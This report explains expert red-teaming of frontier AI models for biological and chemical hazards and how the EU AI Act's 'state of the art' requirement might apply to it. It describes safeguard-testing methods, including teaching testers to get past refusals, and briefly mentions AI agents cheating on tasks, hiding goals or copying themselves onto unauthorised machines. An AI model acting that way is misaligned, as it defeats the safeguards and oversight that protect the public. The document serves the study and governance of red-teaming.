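# Expert red-teaming of frontier AI models and the legal standard of the "state of the art"

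## What expert red-teaming of AI models is

Expert red-teaming is the structured probing of an AI model by people with specialist knowledge of a hazard, who adjust their attempts according to how the model responds. They may be virologists, chemists, nuclear engineers or experts in breaking into computer networks. They work with a model for hours or weeks, usually before its release, to try to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards would stop that person. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

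A general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and nobody specifies in advance everything it will be able to do. Some of the knowledge that makes it useful to a vaccine researcher would also help an attacker. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities before the public gets access, and many of them have written down how they will respond to what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, as sets of conditional promises. For example, a developer may promise to tighten security and restrict access if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can recall the copies, so testing before release is these developers' last chance to find a dangerous ability and withhold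 the model.

Any results that become public appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. A card gives results from one point in time, and *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

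Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, with adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the "state of the art". Red-teaming, which each developer worked out in its own way, now has to meet that legal standard.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military used the term formally as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). A red team's job was to think like the opponent and find what its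 own side had overlooked. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Department of Defense set up standing red teams to argue against prevailing assumptions.

Computer security borrowed the idea before AI developers did. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency sent independent evaluators to look for weaknesses in classified systems as an attacker would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. OpenAI has used outside testers since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 a US executive order defined the practice as an organised search for weak points in an AI system, mostly by adversarial methods, and told developers to share the results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) still called the meaning of the term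 "fuzzy", and the government has since rescinded the order.

Some people who knew red-teaming before it was applied to AI think it has lost some of its scope. A military red team could challenge a plan, including the assumption that it was needed, whereas an AI red team mostly gets a finished model and a chat window. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events and finds the same four steps in most exercises: gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results. It also reports that practitioners from other fields often object to calling this red-teaming. The objection is historically fair, but this narrower activity is what developers do and what a regulator would have to judge.

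### The definition and its neighbours

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its 2023 *What is Red Teaming?* defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition is broad enough to include a student working through a structured list of forbidden questions.

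In a later brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum defines red-team exercises more narrowly, as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive evaluations" that often simulate an attack or deliberate misuse. It treats the back-and-forth between human experts and the model as a key element. Taken together, the two texts give expert red-teaming three conditions: the work follows a plan, at least some of the testers are domain experts (people whose training or work is in the hazard itself, not only in AI), and the testers choose each next step based on what the model has just done. A chemist casually experimenting with a chatbot does not meet these conditions because the work follows no plan, nor does a gifted jailbreaker (someone skilled at getting models to drop their refusals) who knows no chemistry and so lacks the domain expertise.

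Expert red-teaming can test what harmful help a model could give if nothing held it back (capability red-teaming) or whether the protections around the model hold against a determined user (safeguard red-teaming). The difference matters most when the model refuses to answer. A refusal is a good sign for the safeguards, but it does not show whether the model lacks the capability, because the model may still have the knowledge. Capability red-teaming therefore depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the full extent of its abilities in a test.

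Microsoft did both in turn when it built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Forum's case study. More than 20 specialists from across the company first probed the raw model, before Microsoft added any protections. The group also gave access to a few people in national security and interviewed them. Later, more than 50 specialists tested the product with its protections in place and found new risks beyond those listed in the first round. The same order is now common in safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Capability is tested before the developer adds protections, and the remaining risk is analyzed afterward.

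Expert red-teaming often appears in system cards alongside four other methods. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed questions or tasks so that scores are comparable, whereas a red-teamer can abandon an unproductive line of questioning for a more promising one. A controlled trial of human uplift compares the success of people who use the model with that of people who don't. One example is Active Site's 2025 laboratory study, mentioned in a Homeland Security News Wire round-up. Automated red-teaming uses software as the attacker, as when Google DeepMind had one language model write provocative questions for another. Public bug hunts, such as the 19 competitions in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, let outsiders compete to break a model without requiring expertise in a hazard.

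In practice these methods build on each other. *Reality Check* (2025) treats public red-teaming as a complement to expert red-teaming because it widens the range of things people try. A practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) expects automated tools to need human experts for a "cold start", since someone has to supply the first problems and principles in a field with no data. OpenAI has used prompts from human testers as the starting point for automated evaluations. Readers can therefore learn very little about who did what from the statement alone that a developer "red-teamed" a model.

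### One exercise, from scenario to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Before testing a model, the team needs a hazard scenario that sets out who the imagined attacker is, what he wants and what stands in his way. In Anthropic's procedure, as the Forum describes it, domain experts first name the threats that better AI could worsen, then the barriers that now keep people from doing harm, and then tasks that would indicate whether a model lowers those barriers. So far, teams use their own judgement about how narrow to make the scenario. A narrow one makes two exercises easier to compare, but *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) warns that a highly standardised exercise leads to solutions that work only against the threats someone thought of.

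For GPT-4, OpenAI picked 41 people with prior research or experience in the risk areas. They covered about thirteen fields, from biological risk to law and education, with an average of about three people per field. Outsiders make the result more credible because they have less reason to go easy on the product. But they may have research or business interests of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues worry about the head start that early access gives them. There is no agreed standard for who counts as an expert. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, and found expertise requirements ranging from none to professional licences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's safety framework for promising "specialized subject matter experts" without explaining what expertise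 they need.

The experts then need secure access and a version of the model to test. Anthropic gave its biosecurity experts a separate protected interface without the monitoring that runs on its public products. Each choice of version has drawbacks. Ahmad and colleagues note that an early snapshot without protections can reveal raw abilities, but it is awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. A version close to release shows the real protections but leaves little time to act on a finding. Some developers provide a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. There is no agreed list of versions that a test must include, nor a rule for when a later change to the model invalidates the result.

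Testers receive a briefing along with access to the model. It may describe the model, its existing safeguards, the risks of interest and how to write up findings. Anthropic also taught its experts how to get past the model's refusals, which few biologists already know how to do. Feffer and colleagues found that some instructions don't define a harmful answer, while others include catalogues of harms with criteria for each category. It is difficult to decide how much to tell testers, because precise instructions may confine them to a few risks and strategies, while vague ones may leave them without the context they need.

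In a serious exercise, probing takes several sessions. A tester asks a question, checks the answer against what she knows, and rephrases. She gives up on one task and returns to a harder version of another. Microsoft worked in weekly rounds, each covering a few features and risks. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with its biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. Feffer and colleagues found that the time spent typically ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. There is no rule for when to stop. Most budgets end on a set date, so a null result, in which testers don't find the danger they looked for, may reflect the date as much as the model.

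The record of each finding contains the exchange with the model, the type of risk, a grade such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for the grade. It is debatable whether the tester who elicited an answer should also grade it, because she understands it best but has an interest in its being important. Using a different grader costs more, and suitable graders are becoming rare. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, people will need ever more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is.

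After grading the answers, the team has to judge how severe the risk is. According to Anthropic, a single alarming answer is not enough to cause real-world harm, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help across many tasks. The help must also exceed what the attacker could get elsewhere. The judgement therefore depends on whether the team compares the model with a search engine, a textbook, a competitor's model or the developer's own previous model. If each new model is compared with the previous year's, the added help may be small each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, in its discussion of open-weight models, that small increases that are each acceptable can add up to a large one.

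In a report after the testing, a developer can disclose which versions the experts tested and when, what fields the experts came from, and a few examples that influenced its decisions. It cannot safely publish everything, since a detailed account of a weakness could help someone misuse the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind them, and they found published reports that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Developers decide for themselves what to withhold, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are preventing misuse or doing what is convenient.

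Last comes the decision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact calendar for one. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, got revised versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Its main finding concerned a version without the biological filters that normally run alongside the model. On a test of whether the model would help evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, this version refused 2.1 per cent of requests, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. (With full production safeguards, every version had refused throughout.)

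So a report can change a model before release. But this finding came from a benchmark. SecureBio's virology experts had also questioned the model by hand, and many readers of a system card would probably credit them with the finding. The episode also doesn't show what result would have stopped the release. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the exercise. Who should set them, and how bad a finding must be to block a release, remains open.

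### Cases at the edge

The exercise that Mouton and colleagues ran for RAND is a good test of the definition. It used models from the summer of 2023, so its evidence about AI is out of date, but people still cite it as the standard example of a careful red-team study. Twelve teams of three, called "red cells", played malicious actors who had to write a plan for a biological attack. Three cells worked on each of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Three more cells with a different mix of skills brought the total to 15.

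Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone first, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and the highest score of each plan, and scored again. The measure of a plan was its viability *V*, the geometric mean of its biological feasibility *B* and its operational feasibility *O*:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

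This lowers the score of a plan that is strong on only one side. Scores of 5 and 1 give about 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

Cells with a language model averaged 3.30 and cells without one 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such attacks was beyond the models of the time. They acknowledge that with so few cells, the study could only have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would have required a sample ten times as large. They also note that the players may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers.

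The Forum's own list of biology evaluations classifies the study as both a red-team evaluation and a controlled study, which seems right. The main result comes from an uplift trial, since it compares groups of people. The chat logs record red-teaming, since they show the players trying one approach after another on a model. But the red-teaming results are hard to interpret because the models kept their safeguards. One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The low scores could therefore reflect the model's refusals, a lack of ability, or both.

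The condition of domain expertise is more troublesome, because formal expertise is a rough proxy for the ability to find dangers. Each red cell was supposed to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, and not all of the players were specialists in bioterrorism. One of the extra cells consisted of people who knew language models very well but had neither biological nor operational experience, so its work was not expert red-teaming by the definition above. Yet its plan scored highest of all 15, at 5.24. Only four specialists scored that plan, and it did not go through the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the plan's biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research, with little help from the model. One cell is weak evidence,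 but its result fits their broader observation that a cell's membership probably mattered far more than whether it had a language model.

None of this is about current models. In SecureBio's assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the virology test questions it answered, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent.

Grading a model's answers or writing questions for it in advance is not red-teaming, because neither involves adapting the questions to the model's answers. RAND's adjudicators did something close to grading alone with the attack plans. The experts with doctorates who wrote the 542 prompts of BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark for refusals, set questions but did not follow up on the answers. This work may be just as demanding as red-teaming, and an exercise can fail without it, but a system card that counts graders and question-writers as expert red-teamers overstates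 how many experts probed the model for problems. A biologist who sits beside an engineer, reads each answer and tells him what to try next is red-teaming even if he does all the typing, because her judgement steers the probing.

Manipulation and loss of control are harder, since it is unclear who the domain expert would be. Frameworks used to concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and misalignment in 2025. Its overview shows loss of control (an AI system slipping out of human direction) in the frameworks of xAI and Naver. For manipulation, there are at least candidates, such as disinformation researchers and fraud investigators, who each know one form of it.

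Loss of control has no such profession, since nobody has spent a career studying AI systems that escaped their operators in the way a virologist spends one studying viruses. The nearest candidates are alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended, and OpenAI included alignment research among the fields of its GPT-4 testers. But their training is in AI, which is not enough under the definition. Gray Swan instead lists under loss of control a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, without involving a domain expert.

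Splitting the hazard into separate questions is probably sensible. A security specialist can test whether a model could copy itself to machines it has no right to use, and does so as an expert in the full sense, because the question is largely about network intrusion. Testing whether a model hides its goals falls to AI researchers, who may do it very well, but a developer that calls this expert red-teaming uses "expert" in a weaker sense than the word has for a virologist.

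## What "state of the art" means in law

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to meet the "state of the art" but, like many European laws, does not define the term. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* found it in EU laws on medical devices, radio equipment, machinery, data protection and network security, none of which contains a standard definition. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the same gap in its notice *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*

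Legislators leave the term "state of the art" open because technology changes faster than statutes. If a law named one encryption method, everyone would have to use it until parliament amended the law, even after someone had broken the encryption. Schmitz explains that legislators want to leave room for improvement, and that a fixed level of technology would soon be out of date. So somebody else has to work out what the term requires in each case, often after the event.

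"State of the art" has different meanings in different areas of law. A patent examiner compares an invention with the state of the art to see whether it is new. In a product liability case, the state of the art is the knowledge available at the time, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with that knowledge. In safety law and the AI Act, the state of the art is a level of care that someone has to reach.

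### The three steps of the Kalkar decision

The best-known account of that level comes from a dispute about a nuclear fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In December 1972 German authorities granted the reactor a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous plant and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

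In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording. It reasoned that rigid safety rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of people's rights. The court acknowledged that undefined terms leave a "regulatory deficit" that authorities and courts must then fill. But it considered some legal uncertainty tolerable where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule.

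They also described three formulas that a legislature can choose from, and German lawyers have treated these ever since as a three-step scale.

The lowest step is the generally accepted rules of technology. A method meets this standard if most practitioners accept it and it has proved itself in use, even if it isn't the best available. An authority or a court only has to establish what most practitioners think, not whether they are right. Schmitz traces the idea to building law. If a builder installs a staircase according to the relevant DIN standard, issued by Germany's national standards institute, the staircase is presumed to meet the accepted rules, but an unhappy owner can rebut that presumption. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, cites a 1998 Federal Court of Justice judgment that a DIN standard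 may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it. The Constitutional Court's objection to this step is that majority opinion also lags behind technical development.

A legislature that wants more can require the state of the art, which a method can meet before most practitioners have accepted it. German emissions law defines it as a stage of development of advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation that indicates a technique's practical suitability for limiting emissions. The law gives special weight to comparable processes that have succeeded in operation. For example, a new filter might remove far more dust from a furnace's exhaust than the filters most plants use, and might have run well for two years in a few similar plants. If most of the industry has never tried it, it is not a generally accepted rule, but an authority could treat it as the state of the art. This standard is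 harder for the authority to apply, because it cannot decide by counting opinions. It has to hear experts who disagree and judge between them, or, as Schmitz puts it, enter into "technicians' controversies".

According to KAN, a solution meets the state of the art under the guide to the EU's Machinery Directive if it uses the most effective technical means, those means are generally available on the market, and their cost is reasonable given the total cost of that kind of machine and the seriousness of the harm. Manufacturers are not expected to install something that is still under development.

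The Atomic Energy Act uses the highest step, the state of science and technology. KAN describes this as what is "technically feasible at the present time", whereas Schmitz takes it to cover the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet put it into practice. The full German text of the judgment supports Schmitz: if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. So if new research showed that a type of cooling pipe cracks under a load nobody had tested, an operator could not defend the pipes by pointing out that every other reactor has them. The licensing authority makes this assessment and keeps adjusting it, a task for which the Federal Constitutional Court thought the executive better equipped than parliament. Even this standard does not require zero risk. The remaining probability of an accident must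 be as low as possible, and the graver the potential harm, the lower it must be.

A company's budget does not affect where a method stands on this scale. Schmitz calls the state of the art a purely objective criterion, and legal provisions usually address cost separately. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, lists the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art. A small firm can therefore argue that an expensive measure would be disproportionate for it, but not that the expense stops the measure from being state of the art.

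### Placing a measure on the scale

The Kalkar judges did not explain how an engineer should decide which step a given firewall or login procedure belongs to. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, addressed this after a 2015 statute required operators of critical infrastructure to keep to the state of the art without defining it. It published a guideline and later an English edition with ENISA. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), the guideline is not legally binding, but people refer to it in audits, procurement and supervisory assessments. TeleTrusT's *"State of the art" in IT security* calls the guideline a starting point that does not replace legal or technical advice in individual cases.

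The newest edition dates from 2025, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) describes it as completely revised. The security firm CyberCompare reports in a blog review that the new edition still classifies each measure by its recognition among experts and its proof in practice.

Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) explain the scoring in the preceding edition. Evaluators answer a set of simple questions for each of the two dimensions, proof in practice and recognition. Each question has three possible answers, one for each step of the scale, and the evaluators must justify their choice. The answers carry points, and the average determines the measure's position on a diagram with proof in practice on the horizontal axis and recognition on the vertical. Research is on the left, before market entry. State-of-the-art measures come next,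 and generally accepted rules are towards the upper right. A strip along the bottom contains measures that experts hardly recognise, including old ones that attackers have compromised or that the manufacturer no longer supports.

One example is multi-factor authentication, where a user logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Suppose each dimension has three questions, with 1 point for an answer typical of research, 2 for the state of the art and 3 for generally accepted rules. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.) If the evaluators give 2, 2 and 3 for both recognition and proof in practice, each dimension averages (2 + 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.3. Multi-factor authentication then counts as state of the art and is on its way to becoming an accepted rule. *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte*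 (2025), a slide deck by the Austrian consultancy UNINET, also puts it in the state-of-the-art region.

For contrast, the UNINET slides include a constructed example in which post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, does not yet qualify as state of the art. With the same invented points, a new technique might score 2.3 for recognition but only 1 for proof in practice. It would still count as research, however highly experts thought of it, because high recognition does not make up for not having reached the market.

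According to Bartels and colleagues, a measure begins in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and drops out of use if experts lose confidence in it. The move out of research is easy to date, because it happens when someone starts selling the product. The border between state of the art and generally accepted rule is fluid. An organisation therefore cannot prove once and for all that it meets the state of the art, and has to keep comparing its measures with the alternatives.

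The method measures how mature a measure is but not whether it works, a limitation that matters outside IT security. Bartels and colleagues assume that a measure suits its purpose and do not check this for the individual case. To guard against enthusiasm, experts first assess each contribution anonymously, and a panel then discusses it and can reject it. But several of the experts named in the 2023 edition work for companies that sell security products. The scoring covers technical measures, which usually have a launch date. The guideline has no such marker for organisational measures, which are procedures that people carry out. According to the guideline, these often take the form of written standards that others call "best practice". Expert red-teaming is closer to a procedure than to a product, so anyone applying the method to it would need some other sign that it had left the research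 stage.

### Article 55, phrase by phrase

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice are the few most advanced ones. Their providers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

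A protocol is a written procedure, and a tool might be a set of test questions or the software that runs them. The Act doesn't define "standardised", but the most sensible reading is probably that it refers to a procedure several developers or testers share, whether or not a standards body has adopted it. Article 55(2) uses a separate term, "harmonised standard", for procedures from an official standards body, which suggests that "standardised" in Article 55(1) means something wider. But if it covered any written procedure that a single developer follows every time, the word would add little, because different developers' results would not have to be comparable.

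"Reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, so a brilliant tester working under a crude procedure would not satisfy it. The phrase is also stricter than its counterpart in data protection law, where a company takes the state of the art "into account" together with the cost of implementation. Article 55(1)(a) does not mention cost. Proportionality still has a role under Article 56, which provides for codes of practice, but the measures in those codes are proportionate to the risks rather than to the provider's budget.

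The word "including" makes adversarial testing compulsory, so a provider cannot substitute benchmarks for it, however many it runs. The phrase does not require a human tester, let alone a domain expert, and on its face, automated attacks could satisfy it. The recitals mention internal or independent external testing, and Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing. The word "documenting" creates a separate duty. A developer that ran an excellent exercise but kept no record would be in breach, and a regulator could not tell whether the exercise was any good.

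The protocols have to be both standardised and state of the art. These requirements can conflict, because agreeing on a standard method tends to move it away from the forefront of development. Under the international and European guidance that KAN cites, standards bodies should wait to revise a standard until a new technology is sufficiently stable and has established itself on the market. Bartels and colleagues likewise find that a measure moves towards the generally accepted rules as standardisation increases.

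Read literally, Article 55 requires evaluation protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, so a developer that meets only one condition does not comply. Suppose one developer runs the same fixed biology questions as everyone else. Its protocol is standardised but no longer state of the art, because the newest models answer nearly all the questions correctly and the results no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Suppose another developer gives ten virologists a month with a helpful-only model and lets them change their approach every day. This may be the most thorough test anyone has run, but it is not standardised, because there is no common protocol that another team could use to repeat it.

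The two requirements are easier to reconcile if they apply to different parts of an exercise. A protocol can set how testers record and score their findings while leaving them free to choose and update their methods of attack. The text permits this reading, since a "protocol" is about procedure. But the text does not supply the protocol, so a developer who wants to comply has to find one or help write it.

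### Three definitions side by side

What counts as state of the art also depends on the definition. Besides the German definition, the EU's work on AI has produced two others.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act. The request covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not general-purpose models. It described the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice, that need not include research that is still experimental. Much of this wording comes from the standards bodies' own vocabulary.

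The other definition is in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which the European Commission publishes on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Below, "the Code" means only the chapter on safety and security, the part relevant here. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

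| | German law | Standardisation request | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | Advanced process of practical suitability | Developed stage of technical capability | Forefront of research, governance and technology |
| Acceptance | Most practitioners need not accept it | Accepted as good practice | Beyond what providers accept as best |
| Proof in use | Success in comparable operations carries special weight | Rests on consolidated experience | Not part of the definition |
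| Experimental research | Belongs to the highest step | Need not count | Can count |
| Written for | National safety, environmental and IT law | Standards for high-risk AI systems | Providers that sign the Code |

The differences between these definitions affect outcomes. A testing method that every large developer has used for two years and regards as the best available would easily meet the standardisation request's definition. Under the Code it would be best practice, which by definition falls short of the state of the art. A German court would ask whether it was still among the most effective methods or had merely become usual. A technique that one research team published last month after a promising experiment would fall outside the standardisation request's definition but could meet the Code's. German law would probably require at least a successful trial in practice before treating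 it as state of the art.

Acceptance helps a method qualify under the EU's standardisation request, whereas the Code requires a method to go beyond what is already accepted. The Code's approach makes sense because, as Schmitz pointed out before the AI Act, industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. In 2017, for example, Germany's federal IT security office approved the country's first security standard for a whole sector, the water industry. Bartels and colleagues found it unclear which criteria the industry had used to choose its measures or the office had used to approve them. There are far fewer developers of frontier models than waterworks, so what those developers all accept may reflect little more than what a handful of companies find convenient.

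But the Code's definition does not identify who decides what is at the forefront of research, and a method can qualify without anyone having shown that it works. Other parts of the Code partly make up for these weaknesses. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and it also covers testers' qualifications and time. Providers must keep a justification for choosing a best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

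The Code does not demand the state of the art for every measure. Under its recitals, appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The commitment is firmer for model evaluations, which signatories promise will be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code lists red-teaming as a possible evaluation method, along with benchmarks, human uplift studies and simulations. A developer cannot infer from this that its own red-teaming meets the standard, because the list names only kinds of method, and a particular benchmark, for example, can be out of date.

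Another objection to the definition in the standardisation request is that it is circular. The Commission asks for standards that reflect the state of the art. The state of the art is what people accept as good practice, and the usual evidence that they accept a practice is that it appears in a standard. EU product law strengthens this objection because, KAN reports, the Commission assumes in its guide to product rules that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". A committee could then write its members' existing practices into a standard, and the standard would serve as proof that those practices were the state of the art.

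One reply is that the definition also refers to consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, which exist independently of any committee. Another is that a standard can lose authority as technology advances. KAN argues that a standard must reflect the state of the art at least when it is published, and German courts have been willing to find that a standard has fallen behind. Both replies are convincing for machine guards, where decades of accidents provide evidence from outside the committee. They are less convincing for dangerous capabilities in AI models, because there is little experience of real harm and the people who know the methods best are largely those whose work would be judged against the standard.

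EU legislators have avoided this circularity elsewhere. The directive on industrial emissions requires "best available techniques" and defines each word. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" means developed on a scale that allows the industry to use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. Schmitz reports a consensus that the German state of the art in this field is at least as demanding. Under such a definition, an authority first considers what a technique achieves and can require one that the industry has been slow to accept.

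### How much legal weight the Code has

None of the three definitions binds a court interpreting Article 55. Schmitz argues, reasonably, that the German scale would also work at EU level, but EU courts give EU terms their own meaning. The standardisation request was addressed to standards bodies and dealt with a different part of the Act, and the Code's glossary applies only to the Code.

The Code still matters a great deal in practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. According to the European Commission, providers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Samwald and colleagues are more guarded, and state among the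 Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The two statements are compatible because a signatory can use the Code to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that it has not complied.

In August 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. The page still showed the July 2025 text, with no mention of a revision. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, but following a harmonised standard for these duties will, if the standards bodies produce one.

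Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it takes commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The Commission therefore decides first whether a developer's protocols reflected the state of the art, but if the provider challenges a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court makes the final decision.

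## How developers use experts on biological, chemical and nuclear hazards

Anyone judging whether a developer's tests reflect the state of the art will want to compare them with other developers' tests. Published documents show that Anthropic and OpenAI have had experts on weapons hazards red-team their models before release, though they give less detail about OpenAI. But at least one well-known model was released with no reported tests for these hazards.

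### Which developers report it

The most explicit account is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for a model the company released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Panels of domain experts from inside and outside the company probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons.

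OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions red-teaming on biology in only half a sentence, as evidence in addition to the company's benchmarks. SecureBio also assessed the model, partly by hand. OpenAI writes much more about its cyber specialists, whose work is a separate subject.

Google's statements are harder to classify. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. On its *Frontier Safety* web page, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". According to the AI Agent Index, Google mentions red-teaming of the Gemini app by its own trust and safety teams and by unnamed "external raters". The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the content-safety results it lists come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". These statements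 show that people red-team at least one Google product, but not that a biologist or a chemist has done so, because a rater need not know anything about either field.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on CBRN, and Meta has published a safety and preparedness report for its model Muse Spark, one of the documents that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines. Neither fact settles whether experts took part. A company can assess CBRN dangers entirely with benchmarks, so the existence of such a section or report is weak evidence about who did the testing.

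Mistral AI promised state-of-the-art evaluations when it signed the Code of Practice, but it could try to keep that promise without red-teaming, because red-teaming is only one of the methods the Code lists.

The clearest gap concerns DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a high level of detail for Anthropic's tests on biology and chemistry, a moderate level for Google's, and no tests for DeepSeek's R1. R1 is now an old model, so this doesn't show how DeepSeek tests its current ones. The institute found no trial of human uplift at Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, but it found none at OpenAI or Google either, so this is little evidence about Zhipu's red-teaming.

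Safety frameworks mostly don't fill these gaps with firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the task to which open-ended red-teaming is best suited. The scores measure what companies put in writing, not what they do, so a company with a poor framework may still test its models well.

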